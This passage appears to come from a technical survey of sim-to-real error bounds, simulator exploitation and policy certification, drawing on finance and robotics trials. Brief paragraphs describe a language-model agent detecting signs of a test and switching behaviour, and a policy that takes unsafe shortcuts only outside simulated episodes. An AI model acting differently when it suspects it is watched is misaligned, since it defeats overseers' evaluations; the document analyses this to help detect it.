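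*EnvSimBench* tests whether a language model can predict the result of an action when it is given the current state and the rules that implement the action. Because the model receives the exact state, errors from earlier steps don't carry over, and the test measures one-step kernel error. As in the machine example, a good average score doesn't show that the model will be accurate for a trained agent, because the agent may learn to seek out the rare actions that the model gets wrong.

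Applying a Wasserstein bound here also requires a distance between replies. "Refund approved" and "refund refused" differ by one word but have opposite consequences. If the distance counts changed words, a small distance can mean a large change in reward, which makes the stability constant large. A distance based on consequences, such as the bisimulation metric of the previous section, avoids this problem, but someone has to work out the consequences of every reply.

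### Policies that react to the difference

So far, exploitation has meant that a policy acts the same way in the simulator and in reality but gets different results. A policy can also act differently in the two by responding to small differences in its input. For example, generated images may be slightly smoother than a camera's, and simulated prices may lack the rounding of real ones. Suppose one input feature is always 0.00 in the simulator and 0.01 in reality. A policy that holds one share at 0.00 and none at 0.01 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 100.

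The fixed-policy bound is then vacuous. With the formula from the autoregressive example, a Lipschitz constant of 100 gives C₁ ≈ 115. Even if the 0.01 difference in the feature were the simulator's only error, the bound would allow a loss of 1.15, which is more than the 0.44 that the best policy in that example earns.

A fainter sign leads to the same result because the policy's Lipschitz constant grows as fast as the distance shrinks, as in the leaky market. The bound therefore always allows for the full change in behaviour.

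That protection requires a Lipschitz constant computed from the network's weights, because the feature is always 0.00 on simulated inputs and the policy will look perfectly smooth there.

Training only in a simulator doesn't determine what the policy does at 0.01, because no simulated path goes there, so the policy may switch behaviour by accident. Training on a mixture of simulated and real episodes can favour a switch. If the simulator rewards careless grasps that fail in reality, the best policy for the mixture grasps carelessly in the simulator and carefully on the robot. It scores well in both, but its simulated score no longer describes its real behaviour. Switching is more dangerous when the developer penalises unsafe shortcuts only in simulated episodes and those shortcuts increase reward in real ones, because the highest-scoring policy then takes them only in reality.

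*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) classifies the differences between an agent's training and deployment by observations, actions, transitions and rewards. Differences in observations are the ones that could reveal a test. A language-model agent might notice placeholder names, unusually tidy records or a clock that never advances. If it has read many descriptions of software tests, it might connect these signs with testing even if nobody trained it in that simulator. An error bound for this agent needs a distance between texts under which small changes in the text cause only small changes in behaviour. Most natural distances fail this requirement if a single placeholder name can switch the agent's behaviour.

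### Warning signs during training

The most direct sign of exploitation is a growing gap between the **current** policy's simulated and real scores. The simulated score alone is uninformative because it rises both when the policy improves and when it exploits an error. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the real score is about 7 percentage points with 50 trials and 11 with 20, so a 5-point gap could easily be chance. If real trials are expensive, a developer can replay the policy's actions in a trusted physics simulator, as Liu and colleagues did.

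A survey, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), recommends checking whether the simulator ranks successive versions of a policy in the same order as reality. In a related test on a varied set of policies, *PlayWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy. But a high correlation over a wide range of policies can hide mistakes in ranking the best few, which are the ones that matter when choosing what to deploy. Comparing the most recent versions with each other is more informative.

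Developers can also test a simulator on known failures, provided they include successes too. On one group of tasks, the published model that Xu and colleagues tested gave a value above 0.5 to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave a value of 0.5 or below to 99.7% of successes. The model was pessimistic about both, and its values were again no better than chance at separating them. A simulator can therefore become less optimistic without getting better at recognising failure.

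Some signs that a policy is exploiting the simulator's errors can be detected without real trials. If a policy moves far from the behaviour that produced the data, the simulator's accuracy on that data becomes less relevant. *PROWL* (2026) trained a policy to seek out a video model's errors, and tracked its divergence from a fixed reference policy and the speed of its camera movements. With a weak penalty for divergence, the policy learned to swing the camera about twice as fast as under stronger penalties. This produced large prediction errors but did little to help improve the model. Sudden growth in the size or speed of actions is therefore a reason to inspect the policy's behaviour. A rising Lipschitz constant is another, and it also directly weakens the fixed-policy bound.

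Disagreement between several simulators trained on the same data can show where their predictions are unreliable. In maze experiments by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, prediction errors tended to occur where the models disagreed. Disagreement was a less reliable guide in a continuous task, driving a car up a hill. With two candidate predictions per query, choosing queries by disagreement left an error of 0.0050, compared with 0.0004 for choosing them at random. Simulators can also agree on a wrong prediction. If they were trained only on successful grasps, for example, they may all predict success for a grasp that would fail.

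Objects that vanish, jump or pass through each other are easier to spot, and the survey suggests counting how often they appear. *HaWMPO* (2026) uses a continuous "hallucination score" in the reinforcement learning. This may discourage the policy from using errors that the score detects. But the optimiser then searches for errors that the score misses, so a low score at the end of training is weaker evidence than the same score on videos not used in training.

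## What the published trials show

No published trial of these simulators measures both sides of an error bound. Most trials record what a trained policy earned. Those that start from a known process mainly compare summary statistics of real and simulated paths, though some come close to testing the theory.

### Five artificial return series

Aghapour and colleagues first tested their sampler on artificial data, where they could compare it with the true process. They simulated five return series from an ARMA process, in which each value is a weighted sum of recent values and recent random shocks. They trained the sampler on 6,400 periods, gave it and the true process the same 24 periods of history, and drew 2,000 continuations of 100 periods from each. The table shows the average differences between the two sets of continuations, with returns scaled to a standard deviation of about 1.

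| Periods pooled | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with previous period | Correlation between series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.062 |
| First 50 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.055 |
| All 100 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.056 |

The sampler learned how each period depends on the one before. The true correlation between neighbouring periods is about 0.17, and the sampler's correlation was off by 0.015. A sampler that drew each period independently would have been off by about 0.17.

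The error in the mean matters more to an investor. It averaged about 0.09 standard deviations over the first ten periods, whereas chance alone would produce about 0.01 with this many paths. An error of 0.09 standard deviations in the mean of monthly returns would make the annual Sharpe ratio (return per unit of volatility) wrong by 0.09 × √12 ≈ 0.31. The sampler made this error even with seven times as many training periods as the US market data provide.

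The errors hardly grow between 10 and 100 periods, whereas the theorem's bound is useless long before that. So the proof overstates how much errors compound for this process. But the process is also an easy one, because history explains only about 3% of the variance of the next value, and the effect of a shock falls to 16% of its original size after one period and 9% after two.

Aghapour and colleagues also compared the network's score with the exact score, which comes closest to testing the theorem's input. The mean squared error over periods 76 to 100 was 1.008 times the error over periods 1 to 25. However, they measured the error on histories from the true process, and the difficulty in the proof arises when the sampler uses histories it generated itself.

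None of these statistics would detect a well-hidden leak of information about future returns. Suppose the true returns are independent, but the sixth decimal place of each simulated return encodes the sign of the next one. The means, standard deviations and correlations would be practically unchanged, but AW₁ would be at least 0.8 standard deviations for every period after the first. A trained network is unlikely to produce this pattern, but only computing AW₁ could rule it out.

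### Ten industry portfolios

The market trial by Aghapour and colleagues, introduced in the first section, covers 180 monthly decisions over fifteen years. Every portfolio strategy was fully invested and held no short positions.

| Strategy | Annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained in the simulator | 18.8% | 15.3% | 1.22 | 15.7% |
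| Same, without the sampler's correction steps | 14.1% | 14.0% | 1.00 | 21.6% |
| Best one-month portfolio on simulated returns | 20.1% | 21.7% | 0.92 | 23.1% |
| Equal weights | 13.3% | 15.0% | 0.88 | 22.9% |
| Policy trained in a one-lag simulator | 12.6% | 14.6% | 0.87 | 17.7% |
| Best one-month portfolio on the last 60 months | 13.2% | 16.7% | 0.79 | 37.6% |
| Policy trained in a linear Gaussian model | 11.1% | 15.5% | 0.72 | 25.5% |
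| Policy trained on historical scenarios | 9.6% | 17.4% | 0.55 | 27.8% |

The policies trained in the simulator did well over these fifteen years, even though the sampler's training data ended eleven years before the test began. The reinforcement learning algorithm alone can't explain this result, because it did worse than equal weights when trained on historical scenarios.

That comparison doesn't isolate the simulator's effect. The historical version trained on 128 scenarios a year instead of 384, and its policy used only the latest month's returns, while the simulator-trained policy used a summary of the last twelve months. The S&P 500 index, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.82, is also a weak benchmark here because its figures leave out dividends. Adding about 2% a year for them would raise the ratio to roughly 0.95.

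The results leave out trading costs, and Aghapour and colleagues don't report how much the policies traded. If each trade cost 0.1% of its value, selling the whole portfolio and buying a new one every month would cost 2.4% a year and lower the best Sharpe ratio from 1.22 to 1.07. The lead over equal weights would shrink but not disappear.

These results don't test the error bound. Aghapour and colleagues don't report the adapted Wasserstein distance between the simulator and the market, and nobody could compute it from a single market history. They also don't report each policy's score on simulated paths, which would at least have let readers compare predicted and actual results for fifteen separate years.

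### What fifteen years can show

If monthly returns are independent and roughly normal, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio S over fifteen years is about

√( (1 + S²/24) / 15 ).

For S = 1.22 this is 0.27, so the 95% range runs from about 0.7 to 1.7 and includes the 0.88 of equal weights.

Comparing two overlapping ranges is too strict a test, however, because both strategies held US shares in the same months. A market crash lowers both ratios, and much of the luck cancels when we subtract one from the other. How much cancels depends on the correlation between the two strategies' returns:

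| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | Lead over equal weights (0.34), in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 2.8 |

The lead is therefore statistically significant at the 5% level only if the correlation is about 0.8 or more. Two portfolios of US industries could plausibly be that correlated, but Aghapour and colleagues don't report the correlation. The lead of 0.22 over the version without correction steps is less than two standard errors even at a correlation of 0.9.

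These standard errors reflect only randomness in the market. Aghapour and colleagues used one fixed random seed, so the results don't show how much the policies would vary across training runs. The best performer among several strategies also tends to have benefited from chance, like the best-scoring policy in the previous section.

### Thirty industry portfolios

Aghapour and colleagues repeated the trial with the same market divided into 30 industries. The policy trained in the simulator had a Sharpe ratio of 1.10 and an annual return of 15.0%. An equally weighted portfolio had 0.74 and 12.2%, and the best one-month portfolio based on the last 60 months had 0.73 and 13.7%.

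This trial shows that the method can handle more assets with a somewhat larger network. It covers the same 180 months and largely the same market movements, so it doesn't test the method on a different historical period.

In this trial, the portfolio that performed best over one month of simulated returns had a Sharpe ratio of 1.05 and returned 17.5%, more than the trained policy. That strategy has a one-month horizon, so it doesn't need a small adapted distance. Planning over the whole year raised the Sharpe ratio by only 0.05.

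### Where the program departs from the theorem

Even a computed distance and a measured loss would not have tested the published theorem exactly. As described earlier, the program samples in discrete steps, compresses the history, trains without added noise and discards some paths. A few details indicate how much this might matter:

- The recurrent network compresses twelve months of returns, 120 numbers for ten portfolios, into a memory with 20 units in each of two layers.
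- In the ARMA trial, the noise left in the sampler's output was only about 0.45% of a standard deviation, so training on clean histories probably did little harm. But the proof's constants get worse as this noise shrinks. At that level, the appendix's limit on how steeply the score can change is at least 50,000.
- If the program discards a share q of the paths, the total variation distance between the original law and the remaining one is exactly q. Histories that often lead to disaster become too rare, and what follows them looks too safe. Aghapour and colleagues don't report q.

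The stability theorem also assumes a fixed set of allowed share holdings, but an investor who must stay fully invested can hold only what her current wealth buys at current prices. Aghapour and colleagues remark that their dynamic programming method extends to this case, but they don't prove the stability bound for it. They also don't report a Lipschitz constant for any trained policy.

### Half-year paths of the S&P 500

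*Diffusion Models for Adaptive Sequential Data Generation* gives a total variation guarantee for its sampler, which implies an AW guarantee for bounded paths. The paper's trials also began with an ARMA process, this time with strong dependence and paths of 500 steps. The researchers trained on between 256 and 2,048 paths, then compared the first 40 autocorrelations of the generated and training paths with the true values. The relative error was 11% to 13% for the generated paths and 14% to 15% for the training paths.

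A generator is unlikely to contain more information about a process than its training data. A likelier explanation is that autocorrelations estimated from short series are too low on average, and that averaging over more paths doesn't remove this bias. A rough calculation for this process puts the bias at about 15%, which would explain why the error of the training paths barely changed when there were eight times as many. Paths from a perfect simulator would have the same bias, so an error below 15% isn't evidence of a more accurate simulator.

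For the portfolio trial, the researchers divided the daily returns of the S&P 500 from 1990 to 2009 into 40 half-year paths. An investor splits her money between the index and a safe asset, and wants the smallest variance for a target final wealth of 1.10 times her starting wealth. The researchers trained policies by reinforcement learning on different sets of paths and tested them on resampled returns from 2010 to 2019.

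| Training paths | Average final wealth | Half-year Sharpe ratio (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 real | 1.093 | 0.88 (0.04) |
| 40 resampled | 1.093 | 0.91 (0.05) |
| 40 real and 40 from an earlier diffusion method | 1.085 | 0.99 (0.06) |
| 40 real and 40 from the new sampler | 1.073 | 1.00 (0.06) |

Adding generated paths raised the Sharpe ratio, but the results don't show a difference between the two generators. The researchers suggest this is because daily index returns depend little on the distant past, so a sampler that handles long histories well has little advantage. The generated paths also made the policy more cautious, and it missed its wealth target by 0.027 instead of 0.007. With a target of 1.20, the shortfall grew from 0.014 to 0.054. For a second kind of policy, which fits a standard price model and applies its known solution, the new sampler's paths made almost no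 difference (0.546 compared with 0.544).

The standard deviations understate the uncertainty because they come from resampling a single decade, which leaves out variation between decades. Like the trial on industry portfolios, this one tests the policy. It reports neither a total variation distance nor a predicted loss.

### Decisions in known price models

*Time-Causal VAE* goes further in testing its guarantee. The researchers trained their generator on 1,000 five-year paths of monthly prices from the Black–Scholes model, in which returns are independent and normal, then compared several decision problems on real and generated paths.

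In one of these, an investor keeps a constant share of her wealth in the stock and maximises the expected logarithm of her final wealth. The researchers found the best share for 50,000 real paths and the best share for 50,000 generated ones, then tested both shares on both sets. This is the right design for studying transfer because it measures a policy's simulated and real values separately. All four values fell within the range of optimal values from 200 fresh samples of 1,000 real paths each.

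However, the test is lenient. The best share in this market is 2.25 times the investor's wealth, which yields an expected log wealth of 0.556 if she can trade continuously. If a simulator overstated the stock's average annual return by half a percentage point, she would choose 2.375 instead. Her expected log wealth would be 0.614 in the simulator but 0.555 in the real market, and by a rough calculation the researchers' range is wide enough to include both. Her policy would be nearly optimal even though the prediction was off by 0.059. The test is also lenient because a constant share ignores past prices, so it can't exploit a leak.

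The researchers also compared real and generated paths by the value of an option that the holder can exercise early. This is a better check, because an exercise rule reacts to prices and a leak of future information could raise its value. The values were almost indistinguishable over ten random seeds. But they didn't apply the exercise rule learned on generated paths to real ones, so the result concerns only optimal values.

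They also estimated a form of AW. Computing it over all 60 months would have been too slow, so they computed AW₁ for five randomly chosen dates and averaged the results over 100 such choices. They did the same for the Heston model, in which volatility changes randomly over time.

| Paths compared | Black–Scholes | Heston |
|---|---|---|
| Two real samples | 0.367 | 0.505 |
| Real and generated | 0.382 | 0.549 |
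| Real and a model with the wrong volatility | 0.670 | 0.700 |

Two samples from the same process should be at distance zero, so nearly all of the 0.382 is sampling error. The generator is clearly closer to the truth than the model with the wrong volatility, but these numbers don't put an upper limit on how far from the truth it is. The difference between the first two rows is small but probably real, at about three standard errors for Black–Scholes and nine for Heston if the 100 repetitions are independent. The method can also miss a leak from one month to the next, because only about 30% of the random choices include any two consecutive months.

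### The missing test

A direct test would train a generator on data from a known process, compute the AW distance between the two, and compare the predicted loss with the actual loss. Wang's option experiment, described earlier, compares a computed bound with the actual error, but it uses a blurred sample from a market with four possible paths instead of a trained generator.

For one asset and a few months, such a test is feasible:

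1. Simulate a record of 860 observations from a process with known kernels, and train the generator on it.
2. Bound AW₂ from above with an explicit bicausal coupling. Each month, draw a random number U between 0 and 1, and move each path to the U-quantile of its own kernel. To find the generator's quantiles, draw many continuations from the same history.
3. Train a policy in the simulator with a known limit on its Lipschitz constant, and record its simulated value.
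4. Run the policy on the real process, and compute the best real value by working backwards from the last month.
5. Compare the loss and the error in the predicted value with their bounds.

The earlier autoregressive example is a version of this test with a made-up error in place of a trained generator. Suppose instead that a modeller knows the form of that process and estimates only its coefficient, from 860 independent pairs of values. The typical error in the coefficient is 1/√860 ≈ 0.034, which is also the typical AW₂. The bound on the gap between optimal values is then √2 × 0.034 = 0.048, the actual gap is about 0.027, and the trained policy loses nothing. A generator that has to learn the whole kernel from the same pairs would probably have a larger error, which the test would measure.

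The inequality can't fail if its assumptions hold, so a single run would mainly show how loose it is. To test a certificate, a developer would replace the computed distance with a 95% confidence limit estimated from the 860 observations, then repeat the procedure on many new records. With 300 records, she could estimate, to within about 2.5 percentage points, how often the guaranteed value exceeds the real one. The test should also include a simulator with a deliberate leak, to check that the leak shows up in the estimated distance.

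Repeating the test at two, three and six months would also show how fast the distance really grows with the horizon.

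## What to do when the bound is too weak to use

If the floor V(Q, φ) − C₁ · W(P, Q) is lower than what a developer would earn by doing nothing, she can make the problem smaller, train the policy more cautiously, or test the finished policy in the real environment. Making the problem smaller usually takes the least work.

### Shrinking the problem

Each simplification reduces a different part of the bound:

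| Change | What it reduces | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter horizon | Estimation error, the growth of C₁, the order of the moments | Planning for later effects |
| Fewer variables | Estimation error | Some assets or signals |
| Smoother policy | C₁ | Fast reactions |
| Policy that ignores its own past gains | The growth of C₁ with the horizon | Adjusting to progress towards a target |

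A shorter horizon also gives more samples from the same record. The 872 months of US industry returns can be split into 72 separate years or 290 separate quarters. The next table applies the convergence rates for the adapted empirical measure to these counts, omitting the constants and treating the periods as independent.

| Horizon | Separate paths | 10 assets | 3 assets | 1 asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
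| 12 months | 72 | 0.965 | 0.888 | 0.720 |
| 3 months | 290 | 0.828 | 0.533 | 0.242 |
| 1 month | 872 | 0.508 | 0.105 | 0.034 |

The last row applies only to a fixed portfolio. A policy that reacts to last month's return needs paths of at least two months.

How much a short horizon hurts performance depends on the problem. Planning over a year instead of a month raised the Sharpe ratio by only 0.05 in the trial with 30 industries, but by 0.30 with ten. A warehouse whose deliveries take three days would never order anything if its horizon were two days, because the horizon would include the payment but not the delivery.

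Dropping variables narrows what the certificate covers. If the investor merges ten industries into three groups, the certificate applies only to policies that observe and trade those groups, and "near-optimal" means close to the best of those policies.

Smoothing the policy won't make the bound useful if the simulator is poor. In the autoregressive example, C₁ was 1.14 · L + 1.41, so even for a policy that ignores its inputs (L = 0), the bound on the loss is 1.41 times the distance. At a distance of 0.3 that is 0.42, nearly all of what the best policy earns.

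Assuming more about the environment can also reduce the estimation error. Gao and colleagues prove that if each stage is independent of the earlier ones, the exponent in the estimation rate doesn't depend on the horizon, and the AW₁ error grows almost in proportion to the number of stages. For one asset with independent, normal monthly returns and a standard deviation of 5%, 860 observed months give an average W₁ error of about 0.22 percentage points a month. The average AW₁ error over a year is then about 2.6 points, which is small enough to be of some use. But if returns are independent, past returns can't help predict future ones, so an investor whose policy relies on such predictions can't assume independence.

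### Training against the worst nearby law

A developer can also build the simulator's error into training. She picks a radius r and looks for the policy with the best worst-case value:

highest over φ of [ lowest V(P′, φ) over all laws P′ with AW(P′, Q) ≤ r ].

If the real law P lies within radius r of Q, the policy's value in the real environment is at least its worst-case value over all laws within that radius. This worst-case value is never lower than V(Q, φ) − C · r for any valid constant C, and it can be much higher because it depends on what this policy does.

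Finding the worst law within the radius is hard because there are infinitely many candidates, and with three or more stages they form a non-convex set, which rules out the standard methods. The problem can't generally be simplified by solving it one stage at a time, because a worst case over whole paths need not split into worst cases over single stages.

*Mathematical Foundations of Distributionally Robust Multistage Optimization* (Pichler and Shapiro, 2021) shows how much the two can differ. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases equals the largest expected loss over a set of probability laws. Suppose that after some news arrives, the loss is 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. The average over the worst 5% is then 2. But if the news had a probability of 95% or less, the original set contains a law under which the loss is certain to be 10 once the news arrives. Taking the worst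 case over that set again after the news therefore gives 10 instead of 2.

Gao and colleagues prove that the problem splits into stages for the nested distance. They first enlarge the set by requiring causality in only one direction, which makes it convex and allows a stage-by-stage solution. They then show that a small change moves the worst law in the larger set almost into the original set, so the enlargement doesn't change the answer. The proof requires the remaining cost to satisfy a mild continuity condition.

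The result is simplest for AW∞, which uses the largest difference between matched values instead of an average. In terms of costs,

worst cost from now on = today's cost + average over the tree's next outcomes of [ highest worst cost from any value within r of that outcome ].

The adversary may move each new value by up to r, but can't use future values to decide how. In one example, the middle price is 0 and the final price is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The cost is the size of the last move, so the expected cost is 1. With r = 0.1, an adversary limited only by the ordinary Wasserstein distance moves the middle price away from wherever the path will end, which raises the expected cost to 1.2. Under the nested distance, the adversary can't use the final price to choose the middle one, so the expected cost rises only to 1.1.

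This recursion evaluates a given policy. To find the best policy, Gao and colleagues also assume that costs and constraints are linear, that the stages of the scenario tree are independent, that some allowed decision always exists, and that costs can't fall without limit. The worst-case laws may still have dependent stages. For AW₁ and AW₂, the search for a policy works only in a "soft" version, which replaces the radius with a penalty λ on distance. That version also guarantees that the real cost is at most the soft worst-case cost plus λ · AWₚᵖ.

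If only the costs are uncertain, the AW∞ version of the method adds r times the size of each decision to the ordinary objective, so it penalises large positions. In an inventory problem with uncertain demand, the AW₁ version adds a fixed amount to the predicted cost but leaves the decisions on the tree's paths unchanged, so it makes the forecast more cautious without making the policy more cautious.

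Gao and colleagues tested the AW∞ version on a portfolio of five exchange-traded funds. They simulated independent monthly returns from a log-normal distribution fitted to prices from January 2018 to June 2021. Their investor valued a dollar of gain half as much as a dollar of loss. The training trees had three to five stages with 2, 5 or 10 scenarios each, and they repeated every test 30 times. The robust policies had higher average utility on new returns than policies trained on the tree alone, and their results varied less. As the number of scenarios grew, this advantage shrank and the best radius fell. The best radius rose with more stages.

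A second comparison, with trees of up to nine stages, tested the nested-distance method against minimising the average loss in the worst cases. The nested-distance method did better on average with few scenarios and worse with many. The researchers chose both methods' settings by their performance on the test returns.

The radii in these experiments were tuning parameters, so the worst-case values were not certificates. With a radius of 0.5, the adversary can take half the starting value of a holding in a single fund every month. Covering the real law in AW∞ is also harder than in AW₁, because one rare outcome can determine the radius. If a fund can lose 30% in a month and the worst month in the tree is a 12% loss, the radius must be at least 0.18.

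Because P is hard to estimate, a radius large enough to cover it may be too large to yield a useful policy. Suppose an asset earns 1% a month on average. If the adversary can lower the average monthly return by more than 1 percentage point, the best worst-case policy is to hold cash, which has a correct guarantee but doesn't require a simulator to find.

One can judge a single fixed policy using a ball centred on the raw sample paths, even though they don't approach P in AW. Gao and colleagues show that the AW worst case around such a sample equals the ordinary Wasserstein worst case, so the radius only needs to cover P in the ordinary distance.

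### Penalising uncertain regions

Using the same radius everywhere is too cautious if the simulator is accurate in most places. MOPO and MOReL, both published in 2020, are more selective methods for policies trained only on recorded data. Both train several models on the same data and measure their uncertainty. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward where the models are uncertain, while MOReL ends the episode with a low reward when the models disagree too much.

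As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, apply the idea to safety. Their policy must maximise reward while keeping a separate cost, such as the number of collisions, within a budget. They start from domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many copies of a simulator with different masses, frictions and other settings. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the remaining real cost as a function of the state. Their lemma states that

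real cost ≤ average simulated cost + β · L/(1 − β) · (average W₁ kernel error),

where the last average runs over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the simulators. With β = 0.99, L = 1 and a kernel error of 0.01, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by at most 0.99. If the budget is 5, a simulated cost of 4.01 or less is therefore enough.

One of their examples shows why randomisation alone can fail. In a version with numbers filled in, a robot chooses once between a fast and a slow action. Each leads either to a risky state, which gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a harmless state, which gives neither. The fast action leads to the risky state with probability 0.55 in every simulator and 0.60 in reality, and the slow action with probability 0.50 in every simulator and 0.55 in reality. With β = 0.99, reaching the risky state has a total cost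 of 99, and the budget is 54.45. The fast action's expected cost is exactly 54.45 in the simulators, so training selects it, but its expected cost in reality is 59.4.

The lemma corrects this. The kernel error is 0.05 for both actions and L is 100, so the allowance is 0.99 × 100 × 0.05 = 4.95. With this added, the fast action costs 59.4 and the slow one 54.45, which match their real costs.

The main theorem of As and colleagues states that a policy is safe in reality if it stays within the budget after a penalty is added for the worst kernel error of any simulator. Their formula multiplies the error at every step by β · L/(1 − β), although β · L would be enough because the costs already add up over the steps. The theorem still holds with the larger factor, but in this example the penalty would be 495 and neither action would meet the budget.

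Nobody knows the real kernel error, so the program uses a substitute. At each step it draws a next state from each of several simulators, and adds λ times the variance of these states to the cost. As and colleagues prove that this variance, together with some error terms, bounds the kernel error with high probability under further assumptions:

- The real kernel and every simulator's kernel are within a known KL divergence of their average.
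- The states are bounded.
- The sampled next states always have some minimum spread.

The KL condition fails if the real environment can produce a state that no simulator can. The constants also grow with the number of states, so the theorem gives no finite bound for a robot with continuous joint angles.

The variance measures ordinary randomness as well as disagreement. In the two-action example all the simulators agree, yet the variance is about 0.25 for both actions. Setting λ to 19.8 gives almost exactly the right allowance, but you can't find that value from the simulators alone. With a smaller λ the policy sometimes takes the fast action and exceeds the real budget, and with a larger one no policy meets the penalised budget.

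As and colleagues tested the method on two real robots, a remote-controlled race car in five trials per policy and a four-legged Unitree Go1 in ten. The Go1's cost counted the steps at which a joint came too close to the end of its range. Policies trained with the penalty stayed within the budget on both robots, while those trained with domain randomisation alone met it in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality. Randomising the throttle more didn't solve the problem in a simulated version of the race car.

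These results are encouraging, but ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, and five trials with a rate of up to 45%. For the real robot, As and colleagues also recommend starting with a large λ, then lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment is safe only if the initial λ is large enough, which the developer must judge from her knowledge of the robot.

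*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) lists penalties among the common ways to stop a planner from exploiting a learned model. Its method instead trains the model on simulated mistakes and recoveries as well as successes. It then uses 15 to 30 minutes of real data to correct the model's predictions of how the robot moves, while leaving its estimates of reward and value unchanged. This improved performance on all four real tasks, but it doesn't come with a lower bound.

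### Testing the finished policy

If real trials are safe and affordable, the developer can bypass the simulator's error altogether. Suppose each trial gives a score between 0 and 1, and the trials are independent and represent the conditions of use. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average of N scores exceeds the policy's true value by more than m is at most exp(−2Nm²). Setting this to 5% gives

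m = √( log(20) / (2N) ).

With 1,000 trials the margin is 0.039, so an average score of 0.80 certifies a value of at least 0.761 with 95% confidence. The margin does not depend on the number of state variables, the horizon or the quality of the simulator, and it holds even if the policy's actions change abruptly.

The margin shrinks slowly, from 0.27 with 20 trials to 0.12 with 100, and reaching 0.01 takes about 15,000 trials. For success-or-failure scores, an exact binomial limit is often much tighter. If 50 trials all succeed, it certifies a success rate of 94%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives only 83%.

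The trials must sample the range of conditions that the claim covers. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, notes that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. For such a claim, a thousand attempts with ten mugs give a sample size of ten.

An investor can test a policy on recorded prices without risk, but she has only one history to test it on. Even if all 72 years of the record were independent and she had kept them out of training, the margin would be 0.144 times the range of possible annual returns. For returns between −50% and +50%, that is 14 percentage points, more than most portfolios earn in a year.

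This method certifies one fixed policy under the conditions of the test. It doesn't measure how much better another policy could do, and the result no longer applies once the environment changes. The trials must also be safe even though no one has yet shown that the policy is safe, so it may be sensible to start with a cautious policy trained with a penalty.

### Adding simulated trials to real ones

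Most published robot studies use only 20 to 40 real trials per policy, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their method, SureSim, adds many simulated trials without assuming that the simulator is right. They run some tests both in reality and in a simulated copy of the same scene, then estimate

real value ≈ average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) on the paired tests.

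If the simulated average is 0.80 and real scores average 0.10 lower on the paired tests, the estimate is 0.70. A simulator that is always too optimistic by the same amount doesn't bias the estimate, because the correction from the paired tests removes the error. The confidence interval is valid for any number of trials if the scores are bounded and all the scenes are independent draws from the same distribution.

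The saving in real trials depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. If real and simulated scores have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, then with unlimited simulation the method multiplies the number of real trials needed for a given precision by about 2(1 − ρ). It therefore helps only if ρ is above 0.5, and with ρ = 0.72 it could save at most 44% of the real trials.

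Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy was trained on 200 demonstrations of placing a tomato on a plate, and the test measured how well it handled other objects. For each object, they averaged the real scores from five starting positions. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160. They calculate that this saved over 25% of the real tests otherwise needed for the same precision.

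For a second, more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and there was no saving. Extra simulated tests eventually stop helping, because the precision of the estimate of the simulator's bias depends only on the paired tests. For the second policy, they stopped helping after about 500.

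The correction assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same distribution as the real ones, which was only approximately true in these experiments. The extra objects came from a separate online collection. The researchers removed those with no real counterpart, but if the remaining ones were easier to grasp than the real objects, the correction wouldn't fully remove the bias.

Other methods get more information from each real trial. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that scoring partial progress, and stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient, cuts the number of real trials needed to compare two policies by about 45%. In one case, 18 trials scored for partial progress established a difference that would have taken 80 trials scored only as success or failure. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes choosing the most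 informative camera angles, table heights and object positions within a limit of 100 trials. Trials chosen this way aren't a random sample, so Hoeffding's margin doesn't apply to the plain average of their scores.

### When test results guide retraining

Real trials often reveal a fault that the developer wants to fix. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) run a policy on a walking robot, adjust the simulator to match the recorded joint positions, joint velocities and actions, and then retrain the policy. With less than five minutes of real data, this substantially reduced the robot's drift. The method is a practical way to improve a simulator, but it measures mismatch by averaging one-dimensional Wasserstein distances and ignores the order of events, so a small mismatch doesn't bound AW.

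After retraining, the old trials can't certify the new policy, because they tested a different one. The simplest solution is to run new trials for each version and divide the 5% chance of error among the versions. For example, the first version gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. With 1,000 new trials each time, the margin for the fifth version is 0.057, compared with 0.039 if it had the full 5%. If the developer trains ten policies before seeing any test results and gives each 1,000 trials, a margin of 0.051 covers all ten at once, including whichever scores best.

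### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Method to try | What it can guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bound is only slightly too weak | Shorter horizon, fewer variables or a smoother policy | A floor for a simpler problem | The simpler policy may earn less |
| Linear problem, independent stages, defensible radius | Training against the worst law in a nested-distance ball | A floor on real value | The radius may miss P, or be so large that the policy does nothing |
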